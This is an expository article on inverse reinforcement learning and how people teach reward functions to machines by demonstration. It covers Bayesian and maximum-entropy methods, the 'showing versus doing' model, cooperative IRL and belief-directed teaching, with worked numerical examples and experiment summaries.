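# How people teach reward functions to machines by demonstration

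## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A person can teach a machine what matters in a task by performing it instead of writing it down. The machine observes a sequence of states and actions, called a demonstration or trajectory, and infers a reward function, which is a rule that assigns each state a number for how good it is. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour.

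Inferring a reward function from behaviour is appealing because reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive well but doubted that they could put numbers on those trade-offs. They pointed out that people teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating rather than by reciting a reward function.

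Most of the mathematics of IRL describes people who perform a task without trying to teach it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) called this "doing" and distinguished it from "showing", which is performing a task so that an observer learns its reward function. With the models below, we can ask precisely whether people behave differently when they are showing, and whether a machine learns more from them as a result.

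### Markov decision processes

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the chance that an action taken in one state leads to another, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

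For example, a traveller crosses a map made of tiles, and the journey ends at a goal. The state is the tile the traveller is on, the actions are steps to neighbouring tiles, and the reward for each tile is the effort of crossing it, written as a negative number.

A policy π gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on:

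V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s.

The optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and V* stands for that value. IRL leans most heavily on the action value, Q*. It measures how well things go if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves optimally ever after:

Q*(s, a) = R(s) + γE[V*(s′)], where s′ is the next state.

Suppose the traveller comes to a fork where one road to the goal crosses six light tiles and the other crosses four dark ones. If each light tile has a reward of −1, each dark tile −2, and the fork and the goal 0, then without discounting, Q* is −6 for the light road and −8 for the dark one. An optimal traveller therefore takes the light road, although it is longer.

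### Rewards built from features

A reward function could assign every tile its own unrelated number. A learner would then know nothing about any tile the demonstrator had not visited. Most work therefore builds the reward from features, measurable properties of a state such as tile colour:

R(s) = w·f(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

Here f(s) lists the features of state s, and each reward weight in w sets how much its feature raises or lowers the reward. The traveller's map has two features, "light" and "dark", with weights −1 and −2.

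A policy's feature counts, μ, are the sums of the features an agent meets along the way, discounted as before. Because the reward is linear in these features, the policy's value is just w·μ. At the fork, the light road has counts (6, 0) and the dark road has counts (0, 4), which again gives values of −6 and −8.

The weights attach to colours, not places, so a learner that knows them can plan on a map it has never seen, where copying the path would fail. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about motorways, where the traffic is different every time and replaying the expert's steering would not work.

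They also proved that a learner whose policy matches the expert's feature counts closely enough earns nearly as much reward as the expert under any weights of bounded size. The learner therefore does not need to find the true weights to do well in the environment of the demonstrations. The guarantee does not extend to other environments, so the weights matter if the learner has to choose routes on a map with different roads.

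### The Boltzmann model and the posterior

People make mistakes. A learner that expected perfection would have to discard the true reward function the moment the demonstrator slipped once. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, the assumption that people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(a | s, R) = exp(Q*(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q*(s, a′)/λ), where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in s.

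The parameter λ is the temperature. Near zero, the demonstrator almost always picks the best action; as λ grows, choices approach coin-flipping. At the fork, where the roads differ by 2, a temperature of 1 gives the light road 88% of the time, a temperature of 0.5 gives 98%, and a temperature of 4 only 62%. (Notation varies. Ho and colleagues label λ an inverse temperature, although in their formula too a small λ means near-optimal choice.)

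Economists arrived at the same exponential form by assuming instead that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that an economist's model with private random shocks to each option and a machine-learning model with deliberately random choice predict identical behaviour. An observer therefore cannot distinguish error from hidden motive using only a record of states and actions. However, the proof treats hidden motives as independent random draws, which poorly describes someone with a plan.

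Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of choice rule into a method of inference. They assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward, and is not, say, exploring. They also assumed a policy that stays fixed over time and ignores what happened at earlier steps. Under that second condition the probability of a whole trajectory j is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

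P(j | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Any randomness in the transitions adds factors that are the same for every R, so they drop out of the comparison. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each reward function after seeing the demonstration:

P(R | j) = P(j | R)P(R) / Σ P(j | R′)P(R′), where the sum runs over all candidate reward functions R′.

Substituting the Boltzmann formula and taking logarithms makes it clearer what the learner is counting. Up to a constant,

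log P(R | j) = log P(R) + Σₜ [Q*(sₜ, aₜ)/λ − log Σ exp(Q*(sₜ, a′)/λ)],

with Q* computed under R. Each step supports R to the extent that the chosen action beats the alternatives available in that state. A step at which every action is equally good tells the learner nothing.

The prior P(R) represents what the learner knew about the reward function before seeing the demonstrations. Ho and colleagues made all candidates equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir suggested other priors for particular problems, such as one concentrated near zero when most states carry no reward. Because the candidates can't be listed when the weights vary continuously, Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior with a random walk through the space of reward functions. They also proved that a learner who is still uncertain about the reward minimises its expected loss by planning for the average reward function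 under the posterior.

### Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy

Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for a single best set of weights instead of a posterior. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) start from random weights, then repeatedly compute the Boltzmann policy the weights imply and adjust the weights to make the observed actions more probable. They replace the "best action" in the definition of Q* with a smooth blend of actions so that the gradient exists. In their illustration, an expert crosses a 5 × 5 grid from start to goal by a shortest path that misses some puddles. There are many shortest paths, so the expert might have missed the puddles by luck. The algorithm still gives puddles a lower weight than dry ground, because the observed path is more probable if the expert was avoiding them on purpose.

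Maximum-entropy IRL assigns probabilities to whole paths. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) address the problem that many probability distributions over paths produce the same expected feature counts. Among the distributions that match the demonstrator's counts, they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those needed to match the counts. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is proportional to exp(w·f), where w is the reward weights and f is the path's feature counts. To learn the weights, the method subtracts the counts predicted by the current weights from the counts in the demonstrations, then adjusts the weights by the difference.

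The two ways of placing the noise can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first step. The path model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives the separate path one half and the others one quarter each, and its probabilities change for the trip back. Ziebart's team also compared the models on GPS traces they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3% for the action model and 72.4% for a rule based on travel time alone. Learning the drivers' weights therefore improved the match more than the choice of noise model did. The path model does not always perform best.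 In a 16 × 16 grid with short demonstrations, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues found that their method obtained more reward than maximum entropy and five other methods once it had 30 or more trajectories.

These methods date from 2007 to 2011. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that current systems often represent the reward with a neural network and train it by adversarial or other model-free techniques. The largest published application they know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and learned from 110 million trips. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained a Bayesian IRL learner directly on raw pixels, which had not been done before with Bayesian IRL. The older methods still matter for the study of teaching because the early experiments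 used them. Ho and colleagues trained a maximum-likelihood learner, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) trained a maximum-entropy learner in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Back to the fork, but now from the learner's side. The learner sees the traveller take six light tiles rather than four dark ones and does not know the weights. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, express what such a choice reveals as an inequality: the chosen action must be worth at least as much as every alternative, so w·(μ_chosen − μ_other) ≥ 0. Write c for the cost of a light tile and d for the cost of a dark one. Then

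6c ≤ 4d, and so d/c ≥ 1.5.

Suppose a traveller takes a road of six light tiles rather than one of four dark tiles. If the penalty for a dark tile is twice that for a light one, the roads' total penalties are 6 and 8, in units of a light tile's penalty. If it is ten times as large, the totals are 6 and 40. The light road is optimal either way, so the traveller's choice fits both ratios, as well as any other ratio from 1.5 upwards. The demonstration also doesn't determine the overall scale, since doubling both penalties changes no optimal choice. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because it makes every path optimal.

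Adding noise helps less than one might hope. Suppose the learner fixes the light tile's penalty at 1, considers only three possible penalties for the dark tile, treats them as equally likely, and uses a temperature of 1.

| Cost of a dark tile | Q* of the dark road | Probability of taking the light road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.12 | 6% |
| 2 | −8 | 0.88 | 44% |
| 10 | −40 | nearly 1 | 50% |

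One demonstration nearly rules out equal costs but barely distinguishes a dark-tile cost of 2 from one of 10, slightly favouring 10. Maximum likelihood does worse here because the light road keeps getting more probable as the dark tile's cost rises, so the best-fitting cost is infinite unless the designer caps it.

The uncertainty can lead the learner to choose the worse road on a new map. Suppose one road has twelve light tiles and the other has three dark ones. The dark road is better if the penalty for a dark tile is less than 4. The posterior mean of that penalty is about 5.9, so the learner takes the light road and incurs a total penalty of 12. If the true penalty for a dark tile was 2, the total on the dark road would have been 6.

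Watching the same choice again does not help much. A nearly perfect traveller will take the light road every time, whether the ratio is 2 or 10. A careless one with a true ratio of 2 would take the dark road about one time in eight, and a single such slip would nearly rule out a ratio of 10. Watching the traveller at a different fork helps far more. If the traveller takes four dark tiles in preference to twelve light ones, then d/c is at most 3, and the two choices together put it between 1.5 and 3.

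Some ambiguity remains however many forks the learner sees. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to characterise the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Kang's lecture note shows how much ambiguity remains under the exponential choice rule. For any bounded function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward at each step leaves behaviour exactly the same. Summed along a route, the additions cancel except for Φ at the starting state, which no choice can affect. Reducing this ambiguity requires extra structure, such as a restriction on the form of the reward. Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of two tile colours is a severe restriction.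 The doubt between 2 and 10, by contrast, arises because the learner saw only one fork, and a better choice of demonstration can resolve it.

### A demonstrator who acts as if nobody were learning

None of the demonstrators in the models so far would choose that better demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the shared premise of IRL "demonstration by expert", meaning that the person acts optimally, as if the robot did not exist. They count the Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods as noisy versions of this premise. Maximum-likelihood IRL, with its Boltzmann demonstrator, belongs with them.

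The premise is reasonable for the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who had fares to deliver, but much less so for someone asked to teach a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use coffee-making as an example. Making one cup efficiently is a poor way to teach the job, because a good teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the heating plate, though neither improves the cup being made. Similarly, the traveller could step onto a dark tile and straight back just to draw attention to it. A learner using the Boltzmann model can interpret that step only as evidence that dark tiles carry a smaller penalty than it had estimated, or that the traveller is careless.

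## How a teacher chooses a demonstration that rules out other goals

A teacher choosing a demonstration has to consider what else a learner might conclude from it. Psychologists Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, mathematically modelled a simpler case, in which a teacher who knows a concept picks examples so that a learner can guess it. In 2016, Ho and colleagues used the same rule to model how a teacher chooses demonstrations.

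### Teaching by example

Suppose someone wants to teach the concept "even numbers" by showing three numbers, which may repeat. Ho and colleagues compare two options, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Both are truthful, and a person drawing even numbers at random from a finite list would produce either sequence with the same probability. But a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

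Suppose the learner considers only the concepts "even numbers" and "the number 2", thinks them equally likely, and takes the even numbers to run from 2 to 1,000. Three random draws from these 500 even numbers would all be 2 once in 125 million tries, while draws from "the number 2" would always be 2. The learner therefore gives "even numbers" a probability of about 1 in 125 million after seeing {2, 2, 2}, but a probability of 1 after seeing {2, 18, 202}, because "the number 2" can't produce an 18. The two sets are equally probable under the true concept, "even numbers", so the difference comes entirely from how probable they are under the wrong one.

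A helpful teacher therefore ranks examples by the belief they produce. Shafto and colleagues write the probability of choosing data d to teach hypothesis h as

A teacher who wants to convey goal h chooses demonstration d with probability P_Teacher(d | h) = P_Learner(h | d)^α / Σ P_Learner(h | d′)^α, where P_Learner(h | d) is the probability the learner assigns to h after seeing d, and the sum runs over all the demonstrations d′ the teacher could show. When α is positive, the teacher favors demonstrations that make h more probable to the learner and other goals less probable, and a larger α strengthens this preference.

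The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours better examples. At α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that leaves the learner twice as sure. As α grows, the teacher increasingly chooses the example that leaves the learner surest.

Their smallest worked example is a "line game", in which the learner guesses which of six segments of a line the teacher has in mind. The teacher shows two points, each labelled as inside or outside the segment. For one of the segments, three pairs of points fit. Two of these pairs also fit one other segment, so each leaves the learner 50% sure. The third pair fits no other segment, so it leaves the learner certain. At α = 1, the teacher picks the third pair with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or 50%. At α = 10, the probability would be 99.8%.

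Shafto and colleagues model a teacher who sometimes passes over the best example. They point out that this example is best only if the teacher has guessed the learner's assumptions correctly, so spreading the choice over several good examples is safer when that guess may be wrong. They fixed α at 1 throughout their experiments.

People's choices resembled the ones the rule produces. In one experiment, 18 students taught rectangles by clicking on two points, which the computer marked as inside or outside. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points fell in the corners and 97% of the outside points fell in the band nearest the edge. In another, 28 students saw 27 lines of varying length and chose three to convey the spread. Random draws would mostly give three middling lines, but nearly half the students chose a short, a medium and a long one, which conveyed the spread better.

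The learner in this theory also knows that the teacher is being helpful, so it interprets each example differently, and this changes which examples the teacher should choose. Shafto and colleagues repeat the calculation until the answers stop changing. The 2016 model of demonstrations does it only once. Its teacher assumes a literal learner, one that takes the demonstrator to be simply doing the task. Standard IRL methods are literal learners, so the model describes how to teach them.

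### From doing to showing

The model nests one imagined person inside another. At its centre is a doer, who knows the reward function R and follows the Boltzmann policy for it, with no thought of being watched. An observer assumes that it is watching such a doer and forms a posterior over reward functions from the trajectory j, which Ho and colleagues write as P_Observing(R | j). The teacher knows the true R, works out what this observer would believe after each possible trajectory, and chooses accordingly:

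P_Showing(j | R) = P_Observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_Observing(R | j′)^α, where the sum runs over the trajectories j′ open to the teacher.

The model has to start from a doer, even though the doer never appears in the scene. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Communication in Action* by comparing demonstrations with speech. A speaker can build on the literal meanings of words, but an action such as a step to the left has no literal meaning. An observer can still ask what purpose would make the step sensible, and a demonstrator who expects that question can choose her actions with it in mind. In their example, a cyclist takes her hands off the handlebars while a friend is looking. The movement has no conventional meaning, but the friend understands that she can balance without her hands.

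The rule solves the traveller's problem at the fork. There the learner thought a dark tile might be as bad as 1, 2 or 10 light tiles. Seeing the traveller take six light tiles over four dark ones left it 44% sure of the true figure, 2. The teacher could instead record the traveller choosing three dark tiles over twelve light ones. That alone leaves the learner 50% sure, because it rules out 10 but not 1. Recording both choices leaves it 88% sure. The teacher records both 48% of the time at α = 1 and 92% at α = 5.

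The temperature λ describes how error-prone the observer expects a doer to be, so raising it makes the doer more random. The parameter α describes how determined the teacher is to inform, and raising it makes the teacher less random.

### Listing the possible demonstrations

The sum in the showing formula runs over every trajectory the teacher might perform. On a grid there are infinitely many, because the teacher can always take another step. Ho and colleagues make the set finite by imposing a maximum length, l_max, and a minimum probability, p_min. Their algorithm then works as follows.

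1. For each candidate reward function, compute the action values Q* and turn them into a Boltzmann policy with temperature λ.
2. List every trajectory that begins in an allowed starting state, has no more than l_max steps, and has a probability above p_min under at least one of those policies.
3. Make a table with a row for each reward function and a column for each trajectory, and enter the probability that a doer with that reward function would produce that trajectory. Dividing each column by its total gives the observer's posteriors, because all the reward functions start out equally likely.
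4. Raise the posteriors to the power α and divide each row by its total. The row for the true reward function now holds the teacher's probabilities.

A reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues asked why the algorithm needs the threshold p_min, and the published paper defines it without giving a reason. One possible reason is that a posterior depends only on how the probabilities of a trajectory compare across reward functions, not on how large they are. Suppose a doer would follow a bizarre path once in a billion trips under the true reward function and once in a hundred billion under the only alternative. The observer's posterior on the truth would be 99%, so the formula would rate the path as excellent teaching. Bizarre paths are also plentiful, since four actions per tile allow more than a million ten-step sequences. Without a threshold, a teacher with a modest α could draw most of its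 demonstrations from these paths.

The cut-offs thus exclude some demonstrations that a person would reject as too much effort or implausible. The formula itself omits the task's rewards, so it doesn't penalize the teacher for losing points on the way to the goal. In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) say their newer model improves on both the missing task rewards and the fixed list of trajectories, among other things, by having the teacher plan over the observer's beliefs.

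### Two routes to the same goal

The supplement to the 2016 paper proves that a teacher can have a reason to prefer one route over another even when both end at the right goal. The proof uses a grid three tiles wide and two tiles high. The traveller starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the two possible goals are X in the upper left corner and Y in the upper right. Steps carry no penalty, and only the four two-step paths that end at a goal count. The inner route to X goes up and then left, and the outer route goes left and then up. The routes to Y mirror these.

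A doer heading for X has no reason to prefer either route. But a doer heading for Y could end up at X by the inner route after a single mistake, since going up is also a sensible first step towards Y. Ending up at X by the outer route would take two mistakes.

The probabilities of doing in the table below are invented for illustration; the other columns follow from them.

| Route | Doing, goal X | Doing, goal Y | Observer's posterior on X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 20 |
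|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer, to X | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Inner, to X | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Inner, to Y | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.03 | nearly 0 |
| Outer, to Y | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 | nearly 0 |

The posterior is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.01), or 0.98, for the outer route and 0.48/(0.48 + 0.03), or 0.94, for the inner route. The showing formula uses these probabilities, so at α = 1 the teacher barely prefers the outer route, even though the posterior odds are 48 to 1 against 16 to 1. Each unit of α multiplies the odds of the teacher choosing the outer route by about 1.04. The teacher takes that route 69% of the time at α = 20 and 98% of the time at α = 100.

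The ordering doesn't depend on these exact numbers. Let the doer's probabilities of taking the outer and inner routes be a and b when the goal is X, and d and c when it is Y. The posteriors on X are then a/(a + d) for the outer route and b/(b + c) for the inner, and the outer route's is higher whenever ac is greater than bd. That holds if the doer takes the outer route at least as often as the inner one when heading for X, and the inner route more often than the outer one when heading for Y. The size of the preference does depend on the numbers. If the observer expects a clumsier doer, with probabilities of 0.35 for each route when the goal is X and 0.10 and 0.20 for the outer and inner routes when it is Y, the posteriors fall to 0.78 and 0.64. The teacher now prefers the outer route by 55 to 45 even at α = 1, because there is more doubt to remove.

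The final posteriors don't show what an observer believes partway through each route. With the numbers in the table, an observer who sees the traveller go left is already 98% sure of X, while one who sees the traveller go up is still at the initial 50%. The formula scores only finished trajectories, so the outer route doesn't score higher for making the goal clear a step sooner. A person showing the way to someone who is watching might well care how soon the goal becomes clear.

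Three years earlier, in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa had studied a similar choice for robots. They distinguished motion that matches what an observer expects from motion that conveys the robot's goal, and their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict. They don't conflict on the little grid, because the clearer route is also a shortest one. When the clearest path is a detour, a teacher has to choose between that path and a shorter one that conveys the goal less clearly.

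### Why the model predicts looping

The same formula also predicts that a teacher will sometimes go back and repeat a step if the penalty for long paths is small. Ho and colleagues call this looping. It helps when the step is strong evidence for the true goal and the way back isn't evidence for any other goal.

In an invented example, the true goal is either the target or one alternative. A doer takes a certain step forward with probability 0.6 if the goal is the target and 0.2 if it is the alternative, and takes the step back with probability 0.1 either way. Seeing the forward step once raises the odds on the target from even to 3 to 1. The step back leaves the odds unchanged, and repeating the forward step raises them to 9 to 1. After four forward steps they are 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, and the formula sets no limit on how many times the teacher can repeat the step.

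The list of allowed trajectories ends the looping. Each round trip in this example multiplies the path's probability by 0.06 under the true goal and by a smaller number under the other, so a probability threshold, p_min, of one in a million allows four round trips but not a fifth. The length limit can end the looping sooner. A penalty for each step would also work indirectly. It would make a doer less likely to turn back, and a large enough penalty would push the probability of looping paths below p_min.

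The prediction also depends on the observer treating every repetition as new evidence. A literal learner does this because the Boltzmann policy ignores earlier steps, but people may not. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot exaggerate its movements to make its goal clearer, and limited how far the motion could depart from what observers expected. Exaggeration helped within that limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and observers grew less confident that they knew the goal. The robot was not looping on a grid, but the result is a reason to doubt that the tenth repetition teaches as much as the second.

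### Testing the prediction with three goals

In their Experiment 1, Ho and colleagues tested whether people choose the clearer route. They recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. They first practised finding the reward without being told where it was. After that, everyone knew its location on each trial, and only the instructions differed.

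People in the Do group read "The reward is at location &", or whichever symbol applied, and earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. People in the Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location &". Their bonus depended on the task performance of a randomly matched partner who saw their moves but did not know the location. According to the conference proceedings version by Ho and colleagues, both groups completed the same nine trials in the same order, three for each goal.

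A traveller can reach & by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first looks like the start of a trip to #, in the lower right, so the model favours going up first and entering & from the left. For %, it favours entering from above. The researchers counted how often each person used the favoured entrance, out of three trials for each goal. The Show group averaged 1.82 and the Do group 1.05. If the instructions made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001).

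The instructions clearly changed people's routes, but the Show group may not have strongly preferred the informative entrance. Someone with no preference would average 1.5, and the Show group's 1.82 is only about two standard errors above that. More than half of the gap between the groups comes from the Do group, which used the informative entrance less often than someone with no preference would, and the paper doesn't explain why.

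The goal also affected how often people used the favoured entrance. They used it an average of 1.73 times out of three for % and 1.15 times for &. A habit of moving sideways first would produce this pattern, since it leads people to enter % from above and & from below. It can't easily explain the difference between the groups, though, because it raises the count for % and lowers the count for &.

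One reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues asked why a demonstrator would take a disambiguating route when the path ends at the goal anyway, and whether any partners had learned more from it. Another thought the paper could drop the experiment because the coloured-tile experiment that follows makes the same point with a more interesting task. In the published paper, Ho and colleagues treat the redundancy as part of the finding, since people chose the clearer path even though reaching the goal was enough to identify it. However, they report no scores for partners in this experiment, so it shows how people demonstrate but not whether the clearer path helped their partners.

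For the goal #, people also behaved differently when showing than when doing, although the model predicts no difference. Looking over the paths, Ho and colleagues noticed that more people in the Show group seemed to swerve, and then counted the trials on which a person changed direction more than once. The averages were 0.83 out of three for the Show group and 0.26 for the Do group (p = .03). Because they chose this measure after seeing the pattern, the result is weaker evidence than the comparison of entrances.

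They suggest that people swerve to signal that they are heading "directly" for the goal. On a grid without diagonal moves, alternating between two directions is the closest a path can get to a straight line. The model does not represent heading. It multiplies the probabilities of individual steps, and taking much the same steps in a different order changes the product little.

The Do group's paths don't fit the model neatly either. One reviewer pointed out that a goal two steps across and two steps up has six shortest routes, four of which swerve. A doer who chose evenly between equally good steps would swerve on half of such trips, but the Do group swerved on fewer than one in ten. People seem to dislike turning, and the Boltzmann doer has no such preference unless the reward function penalizes turning.

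## What a teacher gives up in order to inform

The 2016 showing formula doesn't count the points that a demonstration loses, but a real teacher still loses them. At the two forks, a teacher has to make two trips to record both choices, with a penalty of 6 for each trip, while a traveller with an errand would make only one.

The experiments in the 2016 paper don't show how much reward people would give up to inform, because they had to give up so little. In the second experiment, Ho and colleagues used a grid with three tile colours, each of which was either safe or took away 2 points. Steps carried no penalty, so people could wander over the safe colours without losing points, and those who were showing won about as many points as those who were doing (p = .80). When informing requires giving up more reward, a model has to put information and task reward on the same scale. There are two well-developed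 ways to do this. One treats the teacher and the learner as partners in a game, and the other gives the teacher a direct reward for improving the observer's beliefs.

### A game with a shared reward

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows, though both know the initial probability of each value. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choices. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward.

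In the game, the value of a lesson is the extra reward the robot later earns because of it, since the game does not directly reward the human for teaching or the robot for learning.

Teaching by demonstration is a two-phase version of the game. In the learning phase the human acts while the robot watches, and in the deployment phase the robot acts alone. If the human behaves like an expert who ignores the robot, the robot's best reply is ordinary IRL, which means forming a posterior over θ and then planning for its average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove that the human's best reply to such a robot need not be to keep behaving like an expert.

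The human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

A robot running IRL relies on this pattern. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Suppose θ is really 0.49.

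| Human makes | Value | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice is two staples. Making one of each costs the human 0.02 and raises the value of the robot's work by 4.1.

The same calculation shows how far θ can be from 0.5 before making one of each stops being worthwhile. When θ is below 0.5, making one of each yields a total of 51, while making two staples yields 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is at least as good when θ is 41/92 (about 0.446) or more. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its replies once the human adopts this policy. If the human makes one of each, θ is between those limits and its average is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples,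 θ is below 0.446 and its average is about 0.22.

Just outside the limits, the human withholds information that the robot could use. At θ = 0.445, 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 staples are worth 49.95, so the robot would gain 0.05 if it knew to choose 50 of each. The human doesn't signal this because they would lose 0.11 by doing so.

Averaged over all values of θ, the human's new policy in this example adds only about 0.27 to an expected total of 69, because θ falls between the limits just 11% of the time. This one case is enough to prove that expert behaviour can be the wrong way to teach a learner that expects it, but it doesn't show how much a teacher could gain in a larger task.

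### Instructive demonstrations in simulation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could solve the paperclip game exhaustively, but a demonstration on a grid has too many possible paths for that. They therefore proposed a shortcut for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The human chooses the demonstration j that maximises

w·μ(j) − η‖μ_w − μ(j)‖².

The first term is the reward the human collects, where w denotes the true weights and μ(j) the demonstration's feature counts. In the second term, μ_w denotes the feature counts the robot would expect on average from someone with those weights. The squared distance between μ(j) and μ_w measures how misleading the demonstration is, and η sets the size of the penalty for it. At η = 0, the human considers only reward.

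The rule suits learners that infer weights by matching feature counts, such as maximum-entropy IRL. Suppose a person has ten time steps to spend at two spots, A and B, which give rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step. An expert would spend all ten at A for a reward of 10, but a robot that matched those counts would conclude that B is worth little. If the robot expects a slightly careless person to spend six steps at A and four at B, the expert's mismatch is 4² + 4² = 32. Spending seven steps at A and three at B earns 9.4 with a mismatch of only 2. At η = 0.05, the expert's demonstration scores 10 − 0.05 × 32 = 8.4, while the seven-three split scores 9.4 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.3, the highest possible. The person gives up 0.6 of reward so that the robot learns about B.

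The simulation used a similar problem on a two-dimensional grid. The human moved from the middle of the map while the robot watched, and then the robot acted alone from a random starting point. There were either 3 or 10 features, each measuring how close a tile was to a fixed point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of reward weights at random and generated both an expert and an instructive demonstration for each. The robot ran maximum-entropy IRL on both kinds of demonstration.

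They scored the robot in three ways. Regret, the main measure, is the reward the robot loses by planning with the weights it inferred instead of the true ones. The second measure compared the inferred and true rewards directly, and the third compared the paths each would make likely. The three scores agreed only loosely, so the researchers analysed them separately. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, with both 3 and 10 features (p < .0001 each time). In their illustrated example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, and the robot learned where that spot was but little else. The instructive path visited both high-reward areas.

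A program produced the "human" demonstrations in this simulation, and it knew which algorithm the robot was running. The result therefore shows that a well-informed teacher can gain by departing from expert behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users would do this, but they didn't test the prediction.

A follow-up simulation varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any demonstration. If it expects perfection, the human can't show it which reward function is correct when many of them share the same optimal path. Expecting moderate noise lets the robot treat small differences in the demonstration as evidence.

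### Rewarding the teacher for the observer's beliefs

In their 2018 follow-up, Ho and colleagues kept the literal observer of the earlier model but changed how the teacher plans. The teacher's state is now a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the task and b is the observer's belief, a probability for each candidate reward function. After each action, the task moves to a new state s′ and the observer updates its belief to b′ by Bayes' rule.

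The reward for each step is

R(s, a, s′) + κ[b′(R) − b(R)].

The first part is the ordinary task reward. The second is the increase in the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function R, multiplied by a weight κ. This part is negative if the step misleads the observer. The value of an action then follows the usual pattern of reward now plus discounted value later:

Q_show(s, b, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + κ(b′(R) − b(R)) + γ max Q_show(s′, b′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′.

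The teacher chooses among actions with the Boltzmann formula, using Q_show in place of Q*. This is belief-directed planning.

If κ = 0, the belief term disappears. The observer's belief doesn't affect the task's transitions or rewards, so Q_show equals Q* and the teacher simply does the task. The same happens if the observer expects the teacher to act at random, because no action changes the observer's belief. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues use β instead of κ and allow other goals for the observer's belief, such as hiding what the teacher is trying to do.

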